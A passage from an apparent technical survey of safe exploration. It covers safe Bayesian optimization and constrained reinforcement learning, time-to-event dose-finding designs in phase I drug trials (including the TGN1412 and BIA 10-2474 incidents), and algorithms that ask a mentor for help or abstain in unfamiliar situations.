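Exploring the whole safe region is wasteful if the task needs only part of it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) addresses this with GoOSE, which takes suggestions from an ordinary algorithm that ignores safety. GoOSE keeps a pessimistic set of states that are safe even if every margin is as low as the data allow, and an optimistic set of states that may still turn out to be safe. If a suggestion is in the pessimistic set, the learner carries it out. If it is only in the optimistic set, GoOSE runs safe tests nearby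 to find out whether it is safe, and requests another suggestion if the tests rule it out. In the paper's experiments, GoOSE needed considerably less data than earlier methods.

### A known policy with slack

These methods suit problems with few dimensions. The drone's 10,000 combinations came from 100 values for each of two numbers, and four numbers at the same resolution would give 100 million. A neural network has far more than four numbers to set. For a learner that uses one, an engineer may instead have a complete policy that is already known to be safe, though perhaps slow or clumsy.

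*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows when a learner can start to depart from a policy known to be safe. This depends on the policy's slack, the gap between its expected harm and the limit. Suppose the limit is 10 per episode and the known policy's expected harm is 6. The learner follows that policy until its pessimistic estimate of the policy's harm falls below 8, halfway between 6 and 10. It then applies the same pessimistic test to new policies as Yu and colleagues' learner, and picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward among those that pass.

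The learner has to wait much longer when the known policy's expected harm is close to the limit. If that harm is 9, the halfway point is 9.5, and the uncertainty has to fall to about 0.5 instead of 2, so the learner needs roughly 16 times as many episodes before it can try anything new. But Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no policy the learner tries exceeds the limit on expected harm, and that regret grows only with the square root of the number of episodes.

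They also cover a learner that is given the safety level of some policy, but not the policy itself. Zero violation may then be impossible, but their second algorithm keeps total violation below a fixed amount however long it runs. Safe episodes can offset unsafe ones in this total.

### A race car with a cautious fallback

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) combines a known safe policy with a world model. Before each action, its method, SOOPER, adds the harm already done in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if the learner takes the action and then follows the safe policy. If the sum is below the harm budget, the learner takes the action. Otherwise, the safe policy chooses the action.

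Suppose the budget is 10 and the learner has used 4. An action with a pessimistic estimate of 5 is allowed, because the total would be 9, but one with an estimate of 7 is not. The actual method also gives later harm less weight. The method resembles the rover's return rule, because the learner always keeps enough of its budget to finish the episode under the safe policy.

The learner practises in the world model. A practice run ends whenever the safe policy would have taken over, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward the safe policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid a takeover only if it can do better by itself. It also gets a bonus for going where the model's predictions are uncertain. As data from those places come in, the harm estimates become less pessimistic and the safe policy takes over less often.

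Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays within its budget with high probability throughout learning, and that its average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof has four main assumptions:

- Random disturbances follow a bell curve.
- The robot's motion, the reward and the harm have known maximum rates of change.
- The complexity of the robot's motion has a known upper bound.
- The safe policy stays within the budget in every version of the world that is plausible at the start.

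In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the safe policy under different physics from what it would face later. SOOPER stayed within its budget in all five and performed at least as well as every other method that did. It also worked with camera images on a task where a cart must swing up a pole, and with a safe policy trained on two million recorded steps.

The final test used a real remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The safe policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, the car eventually earned about twice the safe policy's reward, and it met the safety constraint throughout learning. This is better evidence than simulation alone, but the constraint applies to average harm, so meeting it doesn't mean the car never touched a tyre. In practice, SOOPER also measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks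 disagree. Wendl and colleagues found this measure reliable, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it is.

### When the smoothness bound is wrong

All of these guarantees except Liu and colleagues' depend on numbers describing how smooth the world is, which engineers rarely know. Suppose the margin in the first example can change by 4 per unit instead of 2. A setting 0.3 away that the learner has certified as safe could then be 0.6 below the threshold.

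*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in detail. SafeOpt's proof requires both a maximum rate of change and an upper bound on the curve's norm, a single number for how rough the whole curve is relative to the kernel. The bound is needed to calculate β, but as far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation has used a rule of thumb instead, often a fixed β of 2, 3 or 4. For both the drone and the Mars rover, β was 2.

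They tested the consequences on 100 artificial curves with a true norm of 10, running each version 10,000 times on each curve:

| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst curve | Runs that never got started | Performance, % of best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75 |
| SafeOpt, norm bound too low (2.5) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76 |
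| SafeOpt, correct norm bound (10) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45 |
| SafeOpt, norm bound too high (20) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69 |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90 |

Some curves had far more unsafe runs than the average. With β fixed at 2, about one run in 25 was unsafe overall, but on the worst curve more than one in four was unsafe. An engineer with a single robot can't tell in advance which kind of curve that robot has.

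Berkenkamp and colleagues say that engineers can usually choose cautious values, though this takes more experiments. But doubling the correct bound kept SafeOpt from getting started in about two thirds of runs. Fiedler and colleagues add that nobody knows how to derive the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge, so it isn't clear which values are cautious. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that SafeOpt and related algorithms can't ensure safety in practice while they depend on this bound.

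Fiedler and colleagues' remedy, LoSBO, certifies settings as safe using only a maximum rate of change and a maximum noise level, as in the calculation that gave a distance of 0.2. The Gaussian process still helps to choose which certified setting to test, but a bad model can no longer make an unsafe setting look safe. If both limits are correct, every test is certain to be safe, not just highly likely to be. There is no proof that LoSBO will explore well, though it did in the experiments.

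LoSBO still needs the right maximum rate of change. In the tests, the researchers calculated it from the artificial curves and added 10%, which nobody can do with a new machine. They point out that estimating it from trials is circular, because those trials would already have to be safe.

Other researchers estimate the norm while the learner runs. *PACSBO* (2024) does this, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) adds a proof that its own version is safe. The later paper also objects that a maximum rate of change is about as hard to estimate as the norm. But an estimate from data describes only the settings the learner has tried, and safety may drop sharply just beyond them. As in Heaven or Hell, any guarantee has to assume something about the untried settings. *PACSBO*, for example, assumes that the true curve belongs to the family that its kernel describes.

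The disagreement is about which assumption an engineer can best check. A maximum rate of change has a physical meaning, so someone who knows a machine well may be able to give a sensible limit. When a crash results in nothing worse than a failed run, Fiedler and colleagues recommend algorithms that allow a few crashes and explore more aggressively.

### Safe settings that stay out of reach

Even with correct bounds, SafeOpt never finds a safe region that is cut off from its starting point. Suppose a band of unsafe settings separates two safe regions. A test result good enough to certify a setting on the far side would also certify every closer setting, including some in the unsafe band. Correct bounds rule that out, so the learner stays on its own side. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best setting it can safely reach, which may be much worse than the best safe setting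 overall. Because feedback is one-sided, the learner cannot detect that a better setting exists.

An engineer who knows a second safe setting can supply it as another starting point. *GoSafe* (2021) extends SafeOpt to search for the best safe policy overall. It adds a backup controller that can take over during a trial, so the robot can briefly try a setting it hasn't certified as safe. This works only if danger develops slowly enough for the backup controller to step in before harm occurs.

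## Drug trials in which side effects appear late

A doctor can't take back a drug that a patient has already received, and the harm may show only weeks later, after other patients have had the same dose. Researchers who run phase I trials, usually the first tests of a new drug in people, routinely face this problem and have probably developed more detailed methods for it than anyone else.

A phase I cancer trial looks for the maximum tolerated dose, which *Statistical Frameworks for Time-to-Event Dose-Finding Designs* (Zhou and Ji, 2019) defines as the highest dose whose probability of severe side effects is close to or below a target rate. Side effects severe enough to count towards this rate, such as organ failure, are called dose-limiting toxicities. The target is usually 20% to 30%, according to *Dose Finding Studies for Therapies with Late-Onset Toxicities* (Barnett, Boix and colleagues,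 2021). Doctors accept this much harm because they assume that a stronger dose also works better against the tumour, and because many of the patients have no other treatment left. Unlike a robot learner, which tries to stay well inside its safety limit, these trials search for the limit, usually with only 10 to 50 patients.

The traditional procedure is the 3+3 rule, which needs no statistical model. Three patients get the same dose, and doctors watch them for a fixed period, often 28 days. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, three new patients get the next higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of them has one. Escalation ends if two or more patients at a dose have dose-limiting toxicities.

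If a dose harms each patient with probability p, it passes this test with probability (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² · (1 − p)³. The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients is harmed, and the second is the chance that exactly one is harmed and none of the next three is. A dose that severely harms 30% of patients passes 49% of the time. A dose that severely harms half of them still passes 17% of the time, and the trial then moves up to a higher dose.

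### Results that are still pending

Under the 3+3 rule, a trial must have every result from one group of patients before the next group starts. The wait is short if toxicity appears within days, but many newer cancer drugs cause it late. Barnett and colleagues cite a review of 445 patients in 36 trials, in which 57% of the severe toxicities came after the first cycle of treatment, so a trial that watched patients for only one cycle would have missed them.

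Watching each patient for longer catches more toxicities but slows the trial. In *Bayesian Data Augmentation Dose Finding with Continual Reassessment Method and Delayed Toxicity*, Liu, Yin and Yuan (2013) describe a trial in which a new patient arrived every two weeks but each result took nine weeks. Doctors in such a trial either turn away new patients, some of whom are deteriorating quickly, or choose their doses while several earlier patients' results are pending.

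Counting pending patients as unharmed makes the dose look too safe, because some of them will still fall ill. Leaving them out makes it look too dangerous, because harmed patients are overrepresented in the early results. A harmed patient's result is known on the day of the harm, while an unharmed patient's is known only at the end of the observation window.

### The continual reassessment method

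The continual reassessment method, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher introduced in 1990, replaces the 3+3 rule with a model of how risk rises with dose. It works as follows:

1. Before the trial, the researchers guess the risk of toxicity at each dose. These guesses are the method's prior knowledge.
2. A single adjustable number, θ, moves the whole curve up or down. If the guess for a dose is α, the model's risk for that dose is α^θ. At θ = 1 the curve equals the guesses, a higher θ means that every dose is safer than expected, and a lower θ means that every dose is more dangerous.
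3. After each patient or small group, the researchers update θ to fit the results so far.
4. The next patient gets the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target. Most trials also forbid skipping a dose that nobody has tried.

Suppose the guessed risks of toxicity at five doses are 5%, 10%, 18%, 30% and 45%, and the target risk is 25%. Six patients have finished the window at the third dose, and one of them had a toxicity. The best-fitting θ is 1.04, which gives risks of 4%, 9%, 17%, 28% and 43%, so the next patient gets the fourth dose. If two of the six had had a toxicity, θ would be 0.64, the risks would be 15%, 23%, 33%, 46% and 60%, and the next patient would get the second dose.

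One extra toxicity therefore moves the choice by two doses. In practice the jumps are smaller, because the full method starts with a probability distribution over θ, updates it with the results, and averages the risks over the updated distribution instead of using only the best-fitting θ.

As with the drone's control settings, each test also gives information about untried doses. But the curve can take only certain shapes, so if the true risk rises suddenly between two doses, no value of θ makes the curve fit.

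### Counting part of a patient

In 2000, Cheung and Chappell extended the method to patients whose results are still pending. In their time-to-event version, a patient who has had no toxicity so far is weighted by the share of the observation window they have completed, while a patient who has had a toxicity counts in full immediately.

Suppose the window is 12 weeks, and six patients at one dose have been observed for 12, 12, 6, 6, 3 and 3 weeks without a toxicity. Their weights are 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which sum to 3.5, so together they provide about as much evidence of safety as 3.5 patients who have completed all 12 weeks without a toxicity.

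Now suppose a seventh patient at this dose has a toxicity. If we count everyone, the rate is 1 in 7, or 14%. If we count only finished results, it is 1 in 3, or 33%. The weighted rate is 1 in 4.5, or 22%. With a target of 25%, we would tend to raise the dose based on the first rate and lower it based on the second, but based on the weighted rate, the dose seems about right.

In the model, an unharmed patient with weight w contributes a factor of 1 − w·p, where p is the risk at that dose. Zhou and Ji explain that w should be the share of toxicities within the window that would have appeared by this point in the patient's follow-up. The simple weight is correct if toxicities are spread evenly over the window. If they all came in the last three weeks, the four pending patients in the example would provide no evidence yet, leaving evidence from 2 patients instead of the equivalent of 3.5. Researchers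 could estimate the timing from the trial itself, but Zhou and Ji's simulated trials had only about seven toxicities each, which is very little data for that estimate.

### Rules that override the model

Because a model fitted to so few patients can be badly wrong, Zhou and Ji add three safety rules that apply whatever dose it recommends:

- **Dose exclusion.** Once at least three patients at a dose have results, and the probability that its risk exceeds the target is very high (95% in their simulations), the trial suspends that dose and all higher ones.
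- **Early termination.** If the lowest dose meets the same condition, the trial ends.
- **No escalation without a completed safe result.** The dose can't go up until at least one patient at the current dose has finished the window without a toxicity.

Barnett and colleagues use a similar exclusion rule, based on the first cycle. With a target of 30%, the rule excludes a dose if 3 of 3, 4 of 6 or 5 of 9 patients have toxicities.

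Many trials also pause enrolment when too many results are pending, commonly when results are pending for more than half of the patients at the current dose. The six patients in the example would meet the third safety rule because two have finished, but the trial would still have to pause because the other four haven't.

### What faster trials cost

Liu and colleagues compared four ways of handling pending results in simulated trials of 36 patients. Six patients arrived each month, the observation window was three months, and 70% of toxicities came in its second half. The right dose was the third of six doses.

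| Treatment of pending patients | Trials that found the right dose | Patients dosed above it | Length, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for every result | 61.9% | 9.0 | 36.4 |
| Leave them out | 48.4% | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| Weight them by time observed | 55.9% | 15.5 | 9.0 |
| Estimate their likely results | 56.4% | 10.4 | 8.9 |

Weighting cut the trial from three years to nine months, but 6.5 more patients got too high a dose. The last row shows Liu and colleagues' own method, which estimates from the data when toxicities tend to occur and uses that to fill in the missing results. It was just as fast and avoided most of the extra overdosing.

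In Zhou and Ji's simulations, choosing doses before all results were in shortened trials with almost no loss of accuracy or safety. The simulations compared the mTPI-2 design, which waits for every result, with a version that uses time-to-event weights. With the weights, the average trial shrank from 594 days to 435, the share of trials that found the right dose hardly changed (51.9% and 51.6%), and the share of patients dosed too high fell slightly, from 22.5% to 21.4%. Accuracy and safety probably held up because few results were pending. Patients arrived every ten days and the follow-up window was 28 days, so about three joined during one window, compared with 18 in Liu and colleagues' trials. Zhou and Ji's trials also paused whenever more than half of the results at a dose were pending.

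Even so, about 4% of dose decisions were more aggressive than the complete results would have justified. Another design eliminated these decisions by pausing whenever a pending result could still justify a lower dose. It took 541 days, so it gave up about two thirds of the time saved.

A real pancreatic cancer trial that Liu and colleagues analyse shows how misleading a run of good results can be. Its doctors were looking for a dose of cisplatin with a 20% risk of toxicity, and each result took nine weeks. By day 301, the first ten patients had finished without a toxicity, and the model estimated a 2.7% risk at the highest dose. But only two of the ten had received that dose. Two days later, the next patient on it had a toxicity. Four more patients then received the same dose, and two of them had toxicities. Overall, four of the eight patients on the highest dose had toxicities. The model's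 final estimate of the risk at that dose was 26.4%, and it selected the next lower dose.

### Eight designs compared

Researchers who propose a design usually test it under conditions that suit it. Barnett and colleagues therefore compared eight designs under the same conditions, simulating 5,000 trials of each in every scenario. The trials had six doses, at most 30 patients and three six-week treatment cycles per patient, and a new group of three patients could start after each cycle. If each group had to finish all three cycles before the next began, a trial with ten groups would take 180 weeks.

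These are the results with the full set of stopping rules. Length and number of patients are averages over four scenarios.

| Design | Stopped when every dose was unsafe | Stopped by mistake when the lowest dose was right | Weeks | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-event method | 63% | 42% | 45 | 17 |
| Same, with two adjustable numbers | 73% | 50% | 39 | 14 |
| Separate risk for each cycle | 29% | 11% | 46 | 17 |
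| Model using grades of side effects | 50% | 26% | 41 | 15 |
| Total score for all side effects | 72% | 25% | 29 | 9 |
| TITE-BOIN | 48% | 28% | 38 | 18 |
| TITE-mTPI2 | 51% | 30% | 57 | 16 |
| R-mTPI2 | 53% | 32% | 63 | 16 |

The last three designs choose each dose from a decision table that researchers calculate before the trial. The designs that stopped most reliably when every dose was unsafe also often stopped by mistake. Barnett and colleagues rate the design with a separate risk for each cycle best overall, but when every dose was unsafe, it stopped only 29% of trials and treated 14 patients on average, which they call unacceptable. They rank the time-to-event method with two adjustable numbers second, and it put fewer patients on unsafe doses.

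How often the designs found the right dose depended heavily on the scenario. With only minimal stopping rules, the two-number version was right in 87% of trials when the lowest dose was the right one. When the fourth dose was right and its neighbour was almost as safe, six of the eight designs were right less than 30% of the time. Even a benchmark given every patient's response to every dose was right only half the time in that scenario. When the first-cycle risk jumped from 5% at the third dose to 80% at the fourth, the three table-based designs did best, at 83% to 93%, because they don't assume that risk rises smoothly with dose.

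*Adaptive Weighting for Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method* (Ameyor, Kubuafor and Baidoo, 2026) replaced the fixed weights with weights that depend on when toxicities have occurred so far in the trial. In simulated trials of 30 patients, this reduced the share of patients given too high a dose from 34.0% to 20.2%, or from about ten patients to six. Averaged over three scenarios, the adaptive version found the right dose in 55% of trials, the fixed-weight version in 53%, and the 3+3 rule in 35%. In both time-to-event versions, a patient joined every two weeks and was observed for 12 weeks, so a trial would take about 70 weeks.

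However, the new weights equal the estimated probability that a patient will have a toxicity in the rest of the window. Oddly, this gives a patient who finishes unharmed a weight of zero, whereas Zhou and Ji give that patient full weight. Ignoring the best evidence that a dose is safe would by itself keep doses lower, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from learning when toxicities occur.

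### TGN1412: ten minutes between volunteers

All these designs assume that the first few patients at a new dose won't all be badly harmed. On 13 March 2006, a trial in London gave six healthy men their first dose of TGN1412, an antibody that directly stimulates the immune system's T cells. Two others received a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), the doctors who treated the men afterwards, report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that the first infusion began at 8 a.m. and the others followed at ten-minute intervals.

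Five of the six men on the drug developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions, and all six had muscle pain within 95 minutes. Their blood pressure dropped after about four hours. Within 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill, with lung injury and kidney failure. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

With infusions ten minutes apart, the eighth began at about 9:10. If the first man had been on the drug and had reacted as fast as anyone did, his headache would have started at about 8:50. Five men had already had their infusions by then, so at most three could have been spared. As in the formula for harms before the first alarm, the number harmed depended on how many doses the staff gave during the delay. With two hours between volunteers, the first man's symptoms would have appeared before the second man's infusion, although the staff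 would still have had to treat a headache and muscle pain as a reason to stop. With five hours, they would also have seen the drop in blood pressure.

The British regulator's inquiry blamed the drug rather than the trial's design. Joe Collier, a professor of medicines policy, objected in the BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* that dosing the volunteers one at a time could have reduced the number of serious reactions.

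A British expert group under Gordon Duff then recommended staggered dosing for new drugs that may carry a higher risk. According to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, the first dose should go to one person, with enough time for reactions to develop before anyone gets another dose. The group added that it may be better to test drugs that affect the immune system first on patients with the disease than on healthy volunteers. In its final report, the group also called for cautious dosing, more information sharing, and access to independent experts for regulators (PharmaTimes, *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*, 2006).

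### BIA 10-2474: harm on the fifth day

Nobody knows in advance how long a new drug's harm takes to appear, so it is hard to say how much time is enough. In January 2016, a trial in Rennes was testing BIA 10-2474, which the Portuguese company Bial had developed mainly for nerve pain. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. Healthy volunteers had already taken single doses of up to 100 mg, and others had taken smaller repeated doses. The next group took 50 mg a day. *ANSM Committee Delves Into Nitty-Gritty of Fatal French Phase I Trial* (Brennan, 2016) reports that one volunteer died and five others went to hospital.

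Medical Xpress (2016) summarizes the final report of the committee that the French medicines agency, ANSM, set up to investigate. The harm appeared only on the fifth day of taking 50 mg daily, and not in volunteers who had taken the largest single dose, 100 mg. By the fifth day a volunteer had taken 250 mg in total, and the committee thought the drug had probably built up in the brain.

Waiting a few hours between volunteers might have spared most of the men in London, but it would have made no difference in Rennes. The investigators there would have had to start the second volunteer at least five days after the first to learn from the first one's illness. Starting six people a week apart adds five weeks to each dose group. That is a long delay for a company, though it is shorter than the three-month windows of some cancer trials.

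ANSM also questioned the steps between doses. IFLScience's *Deadly French Drug Trial May Have Used Unsafe Dosage* reports that the two lowest-dose groups took 2.5 and 5 mg and the two highest took 20 and 50 mg. The dose therefore doubled at the first step and rose 2.5-fold at the last. For the same reason, trials that use the continual reassessment method often limit how far a dose can rise. Barnett and colleagues, for example, allow at most double the highest dose tried so far.

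Bial said the investigation had found no breach of current rules. According to Medical Xpress, the committee's first recommendation was that researchers should at least make sure a drug has a chance of being useful.

### What animals predicted

Both trials relied on animal tests to predict harm in people, and the tests for TGN1412 were misleading. In preclinical models, the antibody or its mouse equivalent caused a temporary rise in lymphocytes, a group of white blood cells that includes T cells, with no detectable toxic or inflammatory effects. In the six men, TGN1412 caused severe inflammation, and their lymphocytes almost disappeared within a day.

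People needed a much lower dose of BIA 10-2474 than animal data suggested. According to ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), tests on monkeys implied that blocking the enzyme FAAH completely in people would take 10 to 40 mg. In the volunteers, 0.25 mg blocked about half of the enzyme's activity and 5 mg blocked nearly all of it. The committee judged the prediction from animal data to be at least ten times too high. The 50 mg dose was ten times the dose that had almost the full effect.

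The trial's own measurements were a better guide than the results in monkeys, but the doses kept rising. Blood levels were misleading too, because they made each dose seem to wear off long before it did. FAAH activity hadn't fully recovered 72 hours after a dose, although the drug had almost vanished from the blood by then.

Something other than blocking FAAH seems to have harmed the volunteers. ANSM's *Relevé de conclusions* (2016) states that the cause went beyond FAAH and very probably involved the molecule itself. The drug was not very selective and began to block other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration it needed to block FAAH. For a similar drug from Pfizer, the factor was about 14,000. Bial had tested BIA 10-2474 on only a few of the roughly 300 enzymes in FAAH's family.

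ANSM's *Summary of conclusions* (2016) found that the animal studies nonetheless met the requirements for starting tests on people. Meeting these requirements shows that a company ran the right tests, but not that the animals react as people do.

The Rennes trial also undermines the assumption that a higher dose works better, which is the usual reason for looking for the highest tolerable dose. If a drug already has its full effect at 5 mg, raising the dose adds risk and no benefit. *Dose Finding Studies for Therapies with Late-Onset Safety and Efficacy Outcomes* (Barnett, Boix and colleagues, 2022) therefore extends the time-to-event method to look for a dose that is both safe and effective. The extended method gives partial weight to patients still being followed for benefit, as well as to those still being followed for toxicity.

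### Mild side effects as an early warning

Mild side effects could be used as a warning of severe ones. In the London trial, headaches and muscle pain appeared many hours before organ failure, and they failed as a warning only because the infusions were so close together. In the Rennes trial, the lack of serious harm after single doses wrongly suggested that repeated doses would be safe.

Two of the eight designs that Barnett and colleagues compared use milder side effects to choose doses. One of them, which uses a total score for all side effects, needed only nine patients and 29 weeks on average, far less than any other design. But with the full stopping rules, it was much less likely than the other model-based designs to find the right dose when that dose was high. It often stopped too soon because the rule for deciding when an estimate was precise enough had been written for yes-or-no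 results.

These simulations also can't show whether mild side effects reliably predict severe ones, because the researchers built that link into them. At doses with a first-cycle risk of up to 50%, the chance that a patient's worst side effect in that cycle was moderate equalled the chance of a severe one. A new drug may lack this link. It may cause plenty of nausea but little lasting damage, or, like BIA 10-2474, cause a fatal reaction with no clear warning beforehand.

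## Algorithms that ask for help or hold back when a situation is unfamiliar

A cancer trial can continue after a severe side effect, but in other settings the first serious harm would be irreparable. There, the learner can ask someone who knows which actions are dangerous, or do nothing when it is unsure. Theorists have proved that both approaches can work, but only under assumptions that may be hard to meet.

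The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues studies a learner that, in each round, sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor to choose the action. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The learner tries to maximize the product of these probabilities, which is the chance of finishing the whole run without a catastrophe. It never sees the probabilities, so the mentor's answers are its only feedback.

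### How small the risks have to be

Small risks add up quickly. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 37% over 1,000 actions and about 0.005% over 10,000.

Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. In ordinary online learning, regret is a sum of losses, and it is enough for the average loss per round to approach zero as runs get longer. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner's risk in each round depends on the length of the run, T, in one of three ways. These are the learner's chances of getting through:

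| Risk per round | T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | 0.003% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1/T | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 1/T^1.5 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

The average risk per round approaches zero in every row, but the total risk approaches zero only in the last, which is why Plaut and colleagues set their target for the total. The target requires that a learner preparing for a longer run can choose settings that make its total risk over that run smaller, although total risk can't fall during a run.

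### Using one answer in similar situations

The learner can't ask about every situation, so it has to apply the mentor's answers to slightly different ones. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which limits the risk of doing this. When the learner copies an action the mentor chose in another situation, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from what it would be with the mentor's own choice in the current situation by at most L times the distance between the two situations. If L is 0.1 and the distance is 0.02, copying the action adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

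The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues gives the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer, so a doctor's decision about one is a good guide to the other. If the risk jumped between those two sizes, size alone would be a bad measure of how similar the spots are, and a better measure would treat them as very different.

Without local generalization, a single wrong action could make catastrophe certain. Suppose the mentor does the same thing everywhere except in one narrow range of situations, and the learner doesn't know where that range is. A learner that rarely asks for help will probably never ask about a situation in that range, and will act wrongly when one comes up. The 2024 paper uses this example to prove that even a very simple mentor can be impossible to follow safely.

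### Why a few questions aren't enough in general

Local generalization isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help shrinks toward zero, its total risk approaches 100% in the worst case, even with a perfectly safe mentor. This is true even if the learner knows L and the whole list of future situations in advance.

Suppose a learner has a million rounds and asks 100 questions. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two possible actions. The range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin flip decides which action is right in each. The right action carries no risk. The wrong action's risk is zero at the edges of the section and, with L = 1, peaks at 1 in 20,000 in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, an answer in one section gives no information about the next.

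The learner's 100 questions cover at most 1% of the sections. In the rest it has to guess, so it is wrong in about 495,000 rounds. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. These risks add up to about 12.4, so the chance of getting through every round safely is roughly e^−12.4, or 4 in a million.

The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With only 100 sections, the learner could ask about all of them. With a million, the wrong actions would be so mild that even a learner that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of getting through all the rounds.

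### When a few questions are enough

The proof requires a mentor whose rule becomes more complicated as the run gets longer, with a separate coin flip for every section. Real mentors may follow simpler rules. Plaut and colleagues show that if the mentor's rule belongs to a known family of rules that is simple enough, the learner's total regret and the share of rounds in which it asks both approach zero.

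One measure of a family's simplicity is its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations for which the family contains a rule for every possible way of assigning one of two actions to each situation. Rules of the form "act if the number is above a threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. The result holds for any family with a finite VC dimension, provided the situations are somewhat random and not too concentrated on a few points. If an adversary can choose the situations freely, the family must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement.

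The algorithm works as follows:

1. It gives each candidate rule a weight, picks a rule at random according to the weights, and looks up what that rule recommends.
2. In a random share of rounds it asks the mentor in any case, and lowers the weight of every rule that disagrees with the answer.
3. Before following a recommendation, it checks whether the mentor has already chosen that action in a similar enough situation. If not, it asks.

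The first two steps, a version of the standard learning algorithm Hedge, limit the number of mistakes. The third limits the harm from each mistake to L times the largest distance that counts as similar. The learner's chance of getting through all the rounds differs from the mentor's by at most the sum of the differences in the individual rounds. For example, 100 mistakes that each add at most 0.01 percentage points to the risk add at most 1 percentage point in total.

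The algorithm uses a stricter standard of similarity when the run is longer. If each situation is described by one number, the bound on the number of mistakes over T rounds grows roughly like T^(1/3), but the harm from each mistake falls like T^(−2/3), so the total harm falls like T^(−1/3). The stricter standard makes more situations count as unfamiliar, but the number of questions still grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

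The bounds for this algorithm have large logarithmic factors and unstated constants. For situations on a line, Plaut and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm whose bound has neither. It divides the line into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each, and repeats the mentor's answer there. After using an interval a certain number of times, it splits the interval in half and asks again in the half that has no answer yet. Suppose situations lie between 0 and 1, L = 1, and the mentor switches from one action to the other at a single point. With suitable settings, the algorithm asks at most about 158,000 times in a million rounds, or in 16% of rounds, and adds at most 0.4% to the risk of catastrophe. Over 100 million rounds, it asks in at most 5% of rounds and adds at most 0.04% to the risk.

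### Actions with lasting effects

The 2024 model compares the learner and the mentor on the same list of situations, so it doesn't penalize a learner for getting itself into worse ones. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues instead compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would earn in a separate run from the same start. A learner that gets permanently stuck in a state with no reward, while the mentor reaches one with high reward, therefore falls short by almost all of the mentor's total. The learner has to earn this reward in a Markov decision process where some changes are permanent, nobody resets the environment, and it may never see the same state twice.

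The learner can earn less reward than the mentor by being in worse states or by choosing worse actions in the states it reaches. Plaut and colleagues bound these two losses separately. For the first, they define catastrophe as an action leading the learner away from the states the mentor would likely be in. They conclude that over T rounds, each with a reward of at most 1, an algorithm with a general guarantee against catastrophe loses at most T + 1 times its bound on total added risk. If that bound is 0.1% over a million rounds, the learner loses at most about 1,000 rounds' worth of reward. As far as they know, this is the first such guarantee for an unlimited number of states with irreversible changes and no resets.

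How often the learner asks for help depends heavily on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the upper bound on the share in which it asks is about 3% with one number, 18% with three, 53% with ten and 93% with 100. At 100 numbers, the mentor could be making nearly all the decisions. Most of the questions arise because the learner needs answers for situations across the whole space, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of decisions recorded beforehand could reduce them considerably.

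### Holding back when there is nobody to ask

Liaw and Plaut study a learner without a mentor. In each round it either commits (follows a policy it already has) or abstains, which always earns zero. Committing earns at most 1, but its losses have no limit. The policy does well in one familiar situation, and the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance from there. The learner sees the reward for committing only in rounds when it commits.

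A single careless action can provably have an infinite expected loss. Suppose the first situation is at distance 1 from familiar ground with probability 1/2, at distance 2 with probability 1/4, at distance 4 with probability 1/8, and so on. The average distance is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …, which is infinite. If committing to an action, rather than abstaining, earns 1 minus L times the distance, where L is a positive constant, then the expected loss from committing in the first round is also infinite, and no later success can make up for it. The same argument applies to any learner that ignores how unfamiliar the situation is, even if it first abstains for a fixed number of rounds or commits only with some fixed probability. Many standard bandit algorithms can incur this loss because they begin by trying every action once.

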